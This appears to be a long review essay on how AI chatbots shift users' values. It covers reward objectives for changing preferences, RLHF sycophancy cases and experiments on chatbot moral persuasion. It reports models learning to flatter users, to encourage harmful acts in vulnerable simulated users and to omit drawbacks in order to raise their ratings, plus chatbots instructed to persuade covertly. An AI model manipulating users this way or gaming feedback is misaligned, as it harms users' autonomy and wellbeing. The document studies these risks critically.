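| Real-time reward | θₜ, those she holds at that step | 6 + 6 + 6 = 18 | 4 + 9 + 9 = 22 |
| Initial reward | θ₀, those she started with | 6 + 6 + 6 = 18 | 4 + 4 + 4 = 12 |
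| Final reward | θ_H, those she ends with | 6 + 6 + 6 = 18 | 9 + 9 + 9 = 27 |
| Natural-shifts reward | those she would have held at step t without the system | 18, if she would have stayed in A | 12, if she would have stayed in A |

Under real-time reward, the chatbot maximizes its score by changing Leila's values. It loses two points at the first step, because she doesn't much like the affirming reply while she still wants her friend back, and then gains three at each later step. No mixture of the two replies scores higher than 22. Final reward favors changing her even more, because it no longer scores the first reply by the values that made her dislike it.

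Which policy earns more real-time reward depends on the horizon. Over a single step, the balanced reply earns 6 and the affirming reply 4. Over two steps, the affirming policy earns 13 and the balanced policy 12. Over H steps, the totals are 9H − 5 and 6H, so the affirming policy's lead keeps growing. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for users with two possible states, where the change is predictable and irreversible. If the best long-run average reward is higher after the change than without it, influencing the user earns more real-time reward once the horizon is long enough, however much the user dislikes the transition.

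### Where each objective fails

Real-time reward treats a 9 from one Leila as worth more than a 6 from the other. Carroll and colleagues give a small example that casts doubt on this assumption. In the user's first state, leaving her alone scores 5 and influencing her scores 0. In the second state, the scores are 25 and 20. She prefers to be left alone in both states, but over three steps, leaving her alone earns only 15, while influencing her twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The total is higher only because she gives more generous scores in the second state.

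A defender of real-time reward might answer that if Leila minded being changed, she would have scored the first affirming reply far below 4. But the later Leila could respond by raising her scores, and the earlier Leila could then lower hers again. Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting and see no natural point at which these adjustments would stop.

A plausible reason to use final reward is that people often understand an experience better afterwards. It fails because the person's later judgement counts no matter how they arrived at it.

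Initial reward seems to fix this in Leila's case, where it picks the balanced reply, but it can also block a change she would welcome once she had made it. Suppose Tom has belittled her for years. In state A she wants peace above all else, in state B she wants to be treated decently, and the affirming reply tells her that she is right to object. The totals are still 18 and 12, so initial reward still keeps her in A, which is lock-in on the scale of one person.

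Carroll and colleagues make the same point with two invented users. Bob wants no conspiracy theories, but would want them if he became a believer. Diana is tired and wants no reminders to exercise, but would want them once she had some energy. The two cases have identical states, actions and numbers, but most people would protect Bob from conspiracy theories and at least consider nudging Diana to exercise. If those intuitions are right, no formula based only on the numbers can be right about both. I find this the paper's most important result because it doesn't depend on which objective anyone prefers.

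Rewarding an assistant according to the user's initial values does not reliably prevent influence either. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would be miserable as one. An assistant that serves this ambition pushes him to become a poet, and keeps him one even after the life has turned him against poetry.

The natural-shifts objective scores each reply by the values the user would have had at that step without the chatbot. If Leila would have cooled towards Tom on her own, her cooler values count in the scoring. If p is the probability that she would have been in B without the chatbot, the balanced reply is worth 6 − 3p and the affirming one 4 + 5p, so the affirming reply scores higher whenever p exceeds one in four. A chatbot trained this way would go along with a slide into resentment that a good friend would have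 tried to stop. The objective also gives up on helping her become better than she would have been alone. Working out p would require knowing what she would have done that night instead, such as phoning her sister or lying awake.

The remaining four objectives are more cautious or depend more openly on a value judgment. Constrained real-time reward forbids any policy that alters the user's natural path, which in many settings leaves the system with nothing useful to do. Myopic reward counts only the current step. Privileged reward uses one θ as the correct standard for evaluation, and the developer must defend that choice.

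The last objective, which Carroll and colleagues call ParetoUD, allows influence only if every reachable version of the user rates the policy at least as highly as doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, it picks one that can't be improved for one version of the user without making it worse for another. For Leila, the result depends on what would happen if the AI did nothing. If silence scores zero in both states, every mixture of replies passes, and the rule can't choose between them. If she would otherwise have had balanced advice from her sister, any affirming reply takes the total below 18 by the standards of state A, so only the balanced policy passes.

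Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical. They acknowledge that they use toy examples, which can show that an objective can fail but cannot show how often it would.

### What current training resembles

Carroll and colleagues argue that common training methods come close to maximizing real-time reward, though no developer describes them that way. A recommender system trained to maximize clicks over a long session uses real-time reward, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. A developer who learns someone's preferences once and then trains an assistant on long simulated conversations with that person is instead using initial reward. Relearning the preferences from time to time may not help, because a person who has become attached to her present state will ask to stay in it.

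Standard chatbot training fits two categories in the classification, depending on what counts as a step. If a step is a word or piece of a word, the training looks like final reward, because the rater judges the whole answer after reading it. If a step is a complete reply, it looks like myopic reward.

These matches rest on idealized assumptions. The system must be able to infer a person's θ from the conversation, different people's minds must change by the same rules, and the training must cover enough of the possible cases. Where the assumptions fail, the learned reward blends the values of many people in many moods. Carroll and colleagues regard this blend as a privileged reward that nobody chose, and doubt that it would strike the right balance by luck. They are probably right. The blending also means that the matches are only analogies, and that the theorem about long horizons doesn't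 automatically apply.

### Chatbots trained on single replies

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes training in which the company scores each response separately, using several reward signals. If training uses only these scores, the horizon is one step and the balanced reply to Leila wins by 6 to 4. Training never counts the later 9s that made it worthwhile to change her. This is a good defence against the real-time argument.

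However, this depends on when she gives her rating, and she gives it after reading. If the affirming reply has made her care about vindication by then, she scores it 9, and the balanced reply loses 9 to 6 within a single step. How quickly a reply can change the standard its reader judges it by is an empirical question. A paid rater comparing two answers about somebody else's friend has little at stake and sees both before choosing. Leila seems more likely to be influenced this way, since she is reading only one answer, about Tom, at midnight.

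Comparing answers in pairs also removes one problem with real-time reward. The preference model learns only from the difference between two scores, so it isn't affected when a rater becomes equally more generous to every answer. With a thumbs-up button, a more generous user clicks more often, which raises the reward.

A short horizon doesn't protect users who arrive in state B, since they already rate affirming replies highest. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, each conversation contained a single chatbot reply. The users wanted to do something harmful, such as returning to drugs, and liked being encouraged. Within a few rounds of training, the model encouraged them. When only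 2% of the simulated users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to identify them from hints about their character and behaved properly with the rest.

That setting shows harmful agreement without any change of values, because the users already had their wishes before the conversation. In another setting, closer to Leila's case, the users were undecided about a risky act, and those who went ahead had a good experience and rated the chatbot higher afterwards. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which raised its ratings at the second step. The researchers call this set-up unrealistic, and language models played all the users. The experiment therefore confirms that training can produce such a strategy when ratings reward it, but it doesn't show whether real users' ratings do.

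There is less evidence from real users. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a Meta chatbot partly to get heart reactions, which users left on about one message in a thousand. In a live test, the version trained most strongly for hearts received 28% more of them. Its tone became more bubbly, and too much of this training produced sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!" The chatbot plainly learned to please its users, but nobody measured whether their values changed.

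Han and colleagues preferred hearts to thumbs partly because hearts correlated with retention. Users whose share of hearts was ten percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The reward still applies to a single reply, but the developers chose it with later behaviour in mind. Contented people may both leave hearts and come back, without either causing the other.

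Carroll and colleagues show that a recommender can end up with the policy that long-horizon training would have found, even though each of its choices looks short-sighted. This happens if it always picks the item with the best predicted effect on a long-term measure, such as session length, its developer keeps retraining it on the results, and its predictions are accurate enough. The proof covers a chatbot whose replies are rewarded for their predicted effect on retention, but not Meta's chatbot, because hearts aren't predictions of a long-term effect. OpenAI also looks at usage patterns in small trials before a launch, so behaviour beyond a single reply can affect which model the public gets.

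In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributed the flattery to too much weight on short-term feedback, and OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction heavy weight instead. A longer horizon helps when users come to regret what happened. Clickbait, for example, pleases people at first and disillusions them later, which a short horizon misses. But a user whose values have changed may have no regrets. In Leila's case a longer horizon is the wrong remedy, because extending it from one step to two is exactly what makes training favour changing her.

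Some researchers now train assistants on whole conversations, so the defence that training rewards only single replies doesn't apply to those assistants. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) reports training a small assistant over many turns with simulated users. After training, the assistant met more of the requirements on each task's checklist. Each simulated user had a fixed intent written into its instructions, so the assistant had little room to change what the user wanted, though it would have more with real people asking about their friends.

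### The case for treating preferences as fixed

The simplest argument for a fixed reward function is that developers can build one. Carroll and colleagues assume that they know every state a user could reach, how she would score each reply in that state, and how replies move her from one state to another. Nobody has this information about any user. A developer who tried to get it would have to collect detailed data on what changes people's minds, data that a manipulator would also want.

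*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) proves that training on human feedback with a fixed function leaves expected performance at least as good as before, provided the goal is stable and matches the reward. Training makes replies with higher predicted acceptability more common, so any measure of success that never falls as acceptability rises cannot get worse. According to the same paper, building one fixed set of weights into a model can become a handicap when the goal changes.

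The fixed function is also mathematically valid. Carroll and colleagues prove that once someone has chosen an objective, an ordinary MDP can represent it, if necessary by including the whole history of the interaction in the state. But they argue that the choice of objective doesn't follow from the mathematics. Adding θ to the state and scoring each step by the current θ amounts to choosing real-time reward, even though it looks neutral.

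The argument from short episodes is also reasonable, because most requests take minutes and people's underlying priorities usually take years to shift. Someone who asks for a train time or a corrected paragraph will want much the same thing when the answer arrives. The argument is weaker for a chatbot that remembers its users and talks to them every week, as Ana's did in the earlier job-offer example.

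The argument from respect seems to me the hardest to answer, as it may to anyone who has been given advice they didn't ask for. If Leila says she wants her friend back, she has a claim to help with that. An assistant that weighed her wishes against those of the person she might become would be presumptuous, and every dynamic objective requires somebody to decide which version of Leila counts. A developer who serves Leila as she is now at least isn't making that decision for her.

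A reward function fitted to past ratings reflects what the raters preferred at the time. To respect what users want now, the developer has to keep asking them, but by then the chatbot may have influenced some of their answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the method, says that human preferences change constantly. It also says that developers adopt indirect measures, such as time on a page, without examining how those measures will interact with later training and deployment.

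Assuming that a user's values are fixed is harmless when the system can't change how she evaluates its replies, or when she would rank the replies the same way however her values changed. Fixing a bug usually meets the second condition, because a programmer will still prefer code that runs even if she becomes more patient or more demanding. The assumption is also fairly safe when people judge a reply by a standard they settled on before reading it. Advice about a quarrel can fail to meet any of these three conditions.

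Changed ratings don't prove that values have changed, either. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) examines ways to make the preferences people express fit more closely with the model developers use to interpret them, without trying to change what people actually want. So a drift in Leila's ratings might reflect a new interface or a clearer question, and a developer who treated every such drift as a moral change would overestimate the AI's influence on users' values.

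### Later work: who chooses, and what if nothing changes?

Economists face the same difficulty, because much of welfare economics measures how well off people are by whether they get what they prefer, and this works badly if someone else can alter their preferences. *Post-AGI Economies* (2026) introduces a "welfare selector", a rule for deciding which of a person's preferences count when the context that produces them can be manipulated. Choosing this rule amounts to choosing the objective. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues that satisfying a preference the system induced is not equivalent to the flourishing that comes with an informed commitment the person endorses on reflection and can still revise. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, go further and treat how a person's preferences change over time as the thing to govern.

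In Leila's case the danger was that the chatbot would change her. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, worry about an assistant that keeps people as they are. Their model, built at Google DeepMind, represents a user's values as a point V and the assistant's record of those values as a point M. A third point, E, stands for the values that would serve the user best in present circumstances. For one user, the equations are:

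change in V = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

change in M = λ(V − M)

Here w is how fast the user learns from circumstances, λ is how fast the assistant updates its record, and α is how strongly the assistant draws the user back towards that record. If E moves at a steady speed v, the user eventually trails it by (v/w)(1 + α/λ). Without the assistant's pull, the lag would be v/w. In the simulations, α and λ both default to 0.1, which doubles the lag.

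The distance between the user and the assistant's record settles at v/λ for any α. A user who judges her assistant by how well it knows her therefore gets no warning that both she and it are falling behind. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. They also prove that the combined error of user and assistant always rises with α.

They call α "alignment strength", which makes the theorem sound like a criticism of alignment, though they acknowledge in a note that α may be better thought of as a type of AI influence. The pull towards the past is an assumption of the model, so the theorem gives the size of the lag that such a pull would cause but doesn't show whether real assistants exert one. The experiments they cite show AI systems persuading people, which is good evidence of influence but little evidence of influence back towards what people used to think.

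In the model, a fixed target does no lasting harm if circumstances stop changing, because M catches up with V and the pull disappears. If circumstances keep changing, a higher λ shortens the lag, although the researchers expect that very rapid updating could make assistants swing back and forth. They also propose an adaptive rule that weakens the pull whenever the user's values are far from E. In the simulation, this rule quickly frees the user from the pull after a sudden shock. To use it on Leila, a developer would need to know E, the values she ought to have about Tom.

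## Experiments with chatbots given a moral position

In the formal models, an affirming reply changed Leila's values because the modellers chose numbers that produced that change. Experiments can test whether chatbots have a similar effect on real people. The clearest test uses a directive chatbot, which experimenters instruct to argue for a particular moral position. They can then check whether people's views moved towards that position.

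### Advice about a runaway trolley

The early work used fixed text instead of conversation. For *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked ChatGPT several times in December 2022, two weeks after its release, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Sometimes it argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against. The researchers then showed one of these answers to each participant in an online experiment on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the switch version, someone can divert it onto a track where it will kill one person. In the bridge version, the only way to stop it is to push a large stranger off a bridge into its path. Most people approve of diverting the trolley but disapprove of pushing the stranger.

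The advice influenced people's judgments in both versions. On the bridge, 63% approved of pushing when ChatGPT had argued for it, and 25% when it had argued against it. When the researchers attributed the same texts to a "moral advisor", the figures were 72% and 17%. Afterwards, 80% of participants said they would have given the same verdict without any advice. But the verdicts they said they would have given also depended on which advice they had read, so some must have been mistaken.

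These percentages probably overstate the effect on a casual reader. Krügel and colleagues recruited 1,851 people but, as planned, analysed only the 767 who could afterwards name both the adviser and the advice, which selects for attentive readers. They also had no group without advice, so the effect could have come entirely from the advice to push or entirely from the advice not to.

*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) repeated the bridge experiment with 1,269 people and found similar approval rates, 70% and 27%. Among participants who saw only ChatGPT's recommendation, without its arguments, the rates were 77% and 23%, not significantly different from the rates with arguments. The arguments therefore had no measurable effect, although the ability to argue is one reason to think chatbots differ from ultrasound scanners.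 The researchers suspect that people facing a dilemma welcome any way out, and that chatbots matter mainly because they make advice so easy to get.

Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, added the missing comparison with people who got no advice, using Japanese participants. Without advice, 50.5% approved of the switch and 22.5% of the push. Advice shifted verdicts on the switch, and it made little difference whether people thought it came from ChatGPT or from an expert in morality. Ikeda found no detectable effect on the bridge dilemma, where the American results had been strongest. The people without advice had answered a separate survey three weeks earlier, so that comparison wasn't randomized. But Ikeda did randomize the direction of the advice, which also made no detectable difference to verdicts on the bridge. He suggests that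 verdicts rooted in negative emotion resist advice, but that doesn't explain the American results.

### Telling two motives apart

People may approve of pushing the stranger because they care a great deal about saving five lives or because they care rather little about killing someone, and the share who approve doesn't show which. Gawronski and Ng (2024) point out in *Beyond Trolleyology* that people high in psychopathy approve of such sacrifices more often than others do, and their approval is unlikely to reflect unusual concern for the general good.

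In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to influence these motives separately, using two chatbots they built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The deontological chatbot argued from the view that morality means following certain rules, such as not killing, even when breaking them would do more good. The utilitarian chatbot argued from the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall.

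The researchers scored the results using process dissociation, a method psychologists borrowed from memory research. It uses pairs of dilemmas. *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations* (Ludwig, Reisenzein and Hiemisch, 2020) reproduces an example in which a young mother carrying a child falls in front of your car, and you can avoid them only by swerving into an old lady. This dilemma is incongruent because swerving breaks a rule against harming people but saves more lives. In the congruent version, you would swerve into a group of children, which would both break the rule and cost more lives.

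The method assumes that a person decides by consequences with probability U. When they don't, they reject the act simply because it is harmful with probability D. In a congruent dilemma both routes lead to rejection, so the chance of rejecting the harm is U + (1 − U) × D. In an incongruent dilemma only the second route does, so the chance is (1 − U) × D. Rearranging gives the two scores:

U = share of congruent harms rejected − share of incongruent harms rejected

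D = share of incongruent harms rejected / (1 − U)

Suppose Omar rejects the harm in 9 of 10 congruent dilemmas and 5 of 10 incongruent ones. His utilitarian score is U = 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, and his deontological score is D = 0.5 / 0.6 = 0.83. After talking to the utilitarian chatbot, he rejects the harm in 9 congruent dilemmas and 3 incongruent ones. His utilitarian score rises to U = 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, and his deontological score falls to D = 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75.

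Omar changed his mind about two incongruent dilemmas, which changed both scores. To raise U and keep D at 0.83, he would also have had to reject slightly more of the congruent harms. Kunnari, Sundvall and Laakasuo (2020) show in *Challenges in Process Dissociation Measures for Moral Cognition* that the formulas link the two scores, so it is hard to influence one alone. They also tested how consistent the scores are by splitting the dilemmas in half and comparing each person's results. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the reliability was about 0.30 for U and 0.33 for D. That is poor for describing Omar, but it matters less when researchers compare group averages, because much of the noise cancels out.

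D also can't be calculated for a perfect utilitarian, who rejects every congruent harm and accepts every incongruent one, because U is then 1 and the formula for D divides by zero. Lyu and colleagues had to exclude five such people across their two studies. If any of them became perfect utilitarians by talking to the utilitarian chatbot, the published results slightly understate its effect.

### Twenty dilemmas and a two-week wait

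For the first study, Lyu and colleagues recruited 160 people online and got usable answers from 124. In the first session, everyone judged 20 dilemmas alone, ten of each kind. A week later, the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the chatbots. Participants discussed each dilemma with it and then judged that dilemma again, which took about 50 exchanges in all. Two weeks later, they judged the same 20 dilemmas once more, without a chatbot.

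The table gives the average scores. The researchers rescaled them so that 0 is the average over all three sessions and 1 is about one standard deviation.

| Chatbot | Score | Before | With the chatbot | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | Deontological | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Deontological | Utilitarian | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Utilitarian | Deontological | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
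| Utilitarian | Utilitarian | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Each chatbot raised the score it argued for by more than 0.8 and did not significantly change the other. In the chatbot session, the two groups differed by d = 0.90 on the deontological score and 0.98 on the utilitarian score, both large effects. Two weeks later, the differences had fallen to 0.53 and 0.73. Because participants were randomly assigned to a chatbot, this is strong evidence that a chatbot's moral position can affect people's verdicts.

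Each chatbot's separate effect is harder to determine because no participant judged the dilemmas three times without a chatbot. Practice or second thoughts may explain part of each rise, but they can't explain all of it, since they would have affected both groups alike.

Over two weeks, the gap between the groups shrank from 0.94 to 0.77 on the utilitarian score and from 0.90 to 0.52, or by about two fifths, on the deontological score. Lyu and colleagues describe this decay as slight, which is fair for the utilitarian score but not for the deontological one. They also conclude that utilitarian changes last better, because only the deontological group's decline was statistically significant. But the scores that the chatbots had raised fell by 0.23 and 0.16, which is weak evidence for a difference in durability.

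A bigger problem is that participants saw the same dilemmas every time. Two weeks after arguing about the old lady and the car, they might have remembered what they had decided. Lyu and colleagues think two weeks is long enough to limit such memories, and they interpret the lasting change as a sign that people had internalized the chatbot's principle. However, the study didn't test whether people applied the principle to new dilemmas, as they would if they had internalized it. Rahman and colleagues did use a new dilemma in their follow-up and found no remaining effect, but that was after a single conversation with a chatbot that didn't argue for a position.

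### From dilemmas to policies

In the second study, Lyu and colleagues randomly assigned 274 Americans to the deontological chatbot, the utilitarian chatbot or a control group with no chatbot, and everyone judged the 20 dilemmas once. Compared with the control group, people who talked to the deontological chatbot scored higher on deontology (d = 0.77) and lower on utilitarianism (d = −0.75). The utilitarian chatbot raised utilitarian scores (d = 0.67) but did not significantly change deontological ones. These effects are smaller than the contrasts in the first study, as one would expect, because the first study compared the two opposing chatbots with each other. The second study had no follow-up, so neither study measured a lasting effect against a group without a chatbot.

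Participants then rated, on scales from 1 to 7, how far they agreed with 11 policy proposals and how likely they were to vote for each. The proposals included freedom of choice on abortion, mandatory vaccination, a ban on most private gun ownership, the death penalty, and the use of torture on terrorists. According to Lyu and colleagues, the deontological chatbot made people more deontological, which lowered their agreement with ten of the proposals and their willingness to vote for all 11. The largest effect was a 0.52-point drop in agreement with freedom of choice on abortion. The utilitarian chatbot had no such effect on any policy. The researchers had predicted this, because two people who both care about outcomes may expect different outcomes from the same law.

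These figures are indirect effects from a mediation analysis, which multiplies how much the chatbot raised people's deontological scores by how much less people with higher scores supported the policy. Random assignment supports a causal interpretation of the first quantity, but the second is only a correlation. Kunnari and colleagues note that earlier research found religious people tend to score higher on deontology. Many religious people also oppose abortion for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. The analysis could therefore produce a negative indirect effect even if no participant had changed their mind about abortion.

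A more direct test would compare average support for each policy between people who talked to the deontological chatbot and people who talked to no chatbot. Lyu and colleagues instead base their claim on the indirect effects and report the full results in a supplement.

The direction of the policy effects is also odd. A chatbot that taught respect for moral rules might plausibly turn people against torture, but it is less clear why it would also turn them against legal abortion, gun control and compulsory vaccination. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people who worry about breaking rules prefer to leave things as they are.

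Gawronski and Ng's work suggests a simpler possibility, that people who have just heard the case for "no" 20 times are readier to say no to 11 new policies. In standard dilemmas the deontological answer is almost always to do nothing, so researchers can't distinguish respect for a rule from a general reluctance to act. Gawronski and Ng separate the two with a dilemma in which a man is about to fall off the bridge into the trolley's path. If he falls, the five will live, but you could save him by grabbing his arm. Here the moral rule requires you to act, while doing nothing saves more people. Lyu and colleagues used no dilemmas like this. A consistent deontologist would reject the proposed harm in all 20 of theirs, while a consistent utilitarian would reject it in ten.

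Some of the policies also resemble dilemmas in the standard set, which covers abortion, torture and a vaccine, according to Kunnari and colleagues. Lyu and colleagues stress that their chatbots never discussed politics. But if they used the standard set, as their reference for the method suggests, their participants had talked to a chatbot about abortion and torture shortly before rating policies on both.

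### Pushing ratings towards the middle

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate eight everyday acts from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). The acts included a manager promoting a relative despite her poor performance and a teacher hitting a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class. After rating each act, participants spoke to a chatbot for five minutes, reading its replies on a screen, and then rated the act again.

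For four of the acts, the researchers had instructed the chatbot to get participants to change their ratings without revealing this aim. If someone had rated an act above 5, the chatbot raised mitigating points, such as the pressure the person was under or the chance of putting things right. If the rating was below 5, it raised foreseeable harm and the duties of the person's role. For the other four acts, a second chatbot talked about neutral topics, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. About two weeks later, 47 people rated all eight acts again.

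Among these 47 people, the average rating for acts the chatbot had tried to excuse fell from 7.48 to 6.98 right after the conversation and was 6.81 two weeks later. The average for acts it had tried to condemn rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then 4.67, though only 26 people had given the low ratings needed for this comparison. The average for acts followed by neutral chat barely changed, going from 5.58 to 5.55 and then 5.38.

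Teng and colleagues say that the effects grew stronger over the two weeks, but the immediate and later ratings did not differ significantly in either direction. They report effect sizes of up to 1.58 just after the conversation and up to 2.27 at the follow-up (2.07 in their abstract), which are larger than the usual formula gives. Dividing the shift towards condemnation by the typical spread of the two sets of ratings gives about 0.95 both times, which is still a large effect.

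It is harder to tell whether the chatbot caused the lasting change. Suppose Mei rates the manager 8 on a day when she is annoyed with her own boss, then gives 7 two weeks later, when she is calmer. People who first give an unusually high or low rating tend to give a less extreme one next time, a pattern known as regression to the mean. The chatbot always pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, so they would have tended to move in the same direction without it. The stable average for the neutral conversations doesn't rule this out, because drops in high ratings and rises in low ones would cancel out in the average.

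Teng and colleagues recognized the problem and split the acts followed by neutral chat into those rated above 5 and those rated below. Immediately after the conversation, ratings had moved towards the middle only where the chatbot had argued for a change. This is good evidence that the conversation had an immediate effect.

For the follow-up, however, the researchers compared the second rating with the third, not the first with the third. Over those two weeks, high ratings that had been followed by neutral chat fell significantly, while the ratings that the chatbot had already lowered stayed about the same. The researchers take this to mean that the persuasion lasted. But both sets of ratings may have ended up equally far below where they began, in which case the conversation only brought forward a change that would have happened without it. Comparing the first and third ratings in each set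 would show whether a gap remained.

The study's summary index compares the first rating with the third, and it is higher for the persuasive chatbot (0.158 against 0.030, p = 0.043). But the index scores the two kinds of conversation differently. If Mei's rating drifts from 8 to 7 after she talks to the persuasive chatbot, this counts as a success and scores +0.125, while the same drift after a chat about cats scores −0.125. Ordinary drift towards the middle therefore raises the average for the persuasive chatbot but largely cancels out in the average for the chats about cats. The study is good evidence of an immediate shift but much weaker evidence that the shift lasted two weeks.

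Even the immediate shift may be partly due to spending five minutes thinking about the case, since nobody in the neutral conversations discussed the act they had rated. The researchers could have solved both problems by randomizing the direction of the push for every act, but they did so only when someone's first rating was exactly 5.

Participants also rated how severely each person deserved to be punished, with different results. Overall, the persuasive chatbot shifted these ratings modestly at first (d = 0.31), but the difference was gone two weeks later. When the researchers looked at each direction of persuasion separately, the chatbot's excuses didn't significantly reduce the punishment participants wanted. So a person may come to think the manager's favouritism is less wrong but still want him punished as severely as before.

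Teng and colleagues infer that participants didn't notice the attempt to influence them, because they rated the two chatbots as equally likeable and convincing. These ratings are poor evidence of that, since someone can notice that a friend is trying to persuade them and still like the friend and find the argument convincing. The researchers could have asked participants what they thought the chatbot was trying to do.

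In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) also asked 130 people in Japan for a verdict on the trolley problem, played each a recorded GPT-4o argument against that verdict, and asked them to judge again. About 32% reversed their verdict in the switch version and 37% in the bridge version. Some would have done so without any argument, as happened with 14% of the ratings in Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's retest about a week later. An experimenter beside each participant also reminded them of their first answer before playing the argument, which may have encouraged them to change their answer.

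People who had found the dilemma difficult were more likely to reverse their judgment, whereas trust in AI made no detectable difference. In the bridge dilemma, older adults with lower scores on cognitive tests were especially likely to change their judgment. The effect of age is hard to separate from that of unfamiliarity with language models, because 84% of the younger group had used one before, compared with only 12% of the older group.

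### Human advisers and real money

Few of these experiments show whether a person could have had the same influence. Krügel and Ikeda varied only whom the advice was attributed to, which made little difference. Teng and colleagues suggest that AI influence may outlast human influence, because an earlier study found that conformity to other people's opinions fades within three days. But the two studies used different tasks, and the doubts about Teng and colleagues' follow-up also apply to this comparison. Research on persuasion in general is mixed. Tamura and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found no consistent difference between humans and language models, while *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports an advantage for AI.

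In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided in advance how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity. Before deciding, some discussed it live with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it live with another participant, and some didn't discuss it with anyone. The researchers didn't tell either kind of adviser to take a side.

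Participants rated the AI as more trustworthy than the human (d = 0.92) and its advice as more convincing (d = 0.91). Yet average donations were £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 after talking to nobody, and none of these differences was statistically significant. A modest effect is still possible, since the figures are compatible with the AI having reduced donations by as much as £10. Still, participants' opinion of the AI's advice was a poor guide to whether it changed how much they gave.

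This null result is compatible with Lyu and colleagues' findings. Their chatbots argued for one principle through 20 dilemmas and influenced verdicts with no money at stake, whereas Maier's advisers had no instructions to persuade and the decision involved real money. None of these experiments instructed a chatbot to argue for or against giving away real money, so it is unclear whether the instructions or the money explains the difference.

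### When the chatbot's position can change

Teng and colleagues turned a commercial chatbot into a covert persuader with a page or two of instructions and no extra training. Any company that runs a chatbot could do the same, so it matters who chooses a model's principles. Both Teng's and Lyu's teams used models that are now well behind the best, so newer ones may be more persuasive.

Ordinary users rarely meet a chatbot with such instructions. In their second paper, Krügel and colleagues noted that ChatGPT now recognized the trolley problem and no longer advised for or against the sacrifice. When an ordinary chatbot does take a position, it may not do so consistently. When Maier and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5.5 directly how to divide the £97, it gave everything to charity in all 20 trials. In conversation with participants, it suggested an amount about two thirds of the time, and the average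 was £36.70, compared with £35.90 for human advisers who named a figure.

The researchers conclude that the model had adapted to the people it was advising. A directive experiment prevents this by fixing the chatbot's position in advance, so it can measure how much people shift towards that position but not how much the chatbot would otherwise have adapted to them. To predict how an ordinary chatbot affects its users' moral judgements, researchers would need to know what it says to people who already disagree with one another, and how much of that it still says after they object.

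## Experiments with chatbots not told to persuade

When a chatbot has not been told to persuade, researchers must first test whether it influences users' views in any direction. Rahman and colleagues forbade their chatbots to recommend anything and tested whether users' values still changed. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a chatbot agrees with its user, which many chatbots do without special instructions.

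### Schwartz's circle of values

Rahman and colleagues measured values with a scheme by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. The current version arranges 19 values in a circle according to how compatible they are. Adjacent values tend to go together, so someone who wants to achieve a great deal will often want influence as well. Values on opposite sides are hard to pursue at the same time, such as getting ahead of colleagues and looking after a sick neighbour.

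Schwartz's circle of values has four groups. Self-Enhancement (achievement and power) lies opposite Self-Transcendence (care for other people, near and far), and Openness to Change (independence and novelty) lies opposite Conservation (security, tradition and conformity). Schwartz also classes Openness to Change and Self-Enhancement as personal focus, because they concern a person's own interests, and Conservation and Self-Transcendence as social focus, because they concern relations with others.

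The matching questionnaire contains 57 short portraits of people who care about something. Respondents rate how much each person resembles them, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). Rahman and colleagues split the portraits into three sets of 19, so participants never rated the same one twice and couldn't repeat remembered answers, as those in Lyu's follow-up might have done. In a pilot with 100 people, each set's scores correlated with the full questionnaire's at 0.88 or higher.

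The main outcome is a difference between two averages:

personal focus = (4 × Openness + 3 × Self-Enhancement) / 7 − (Conservation + Self-Transcendence) / 2

The weights reflect how many portraits each group has. Suppose Ben scores 4.5 on Openness, 3.5 on Self-Enhancement, 4 on Conservation and 5 on Self-Transcendence. His result is 4.07 − 4.5 = −0.43, so he leans towards social focus. After a conversation, his Self-Enhancement rises to 4.5 and nothing else changes, so his result becomes 4.5 − 4.5 = 0. Ben still cares about other people as much as before, but he no longer puts their interests ahead of his own.

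### A thinking partner without recommendations

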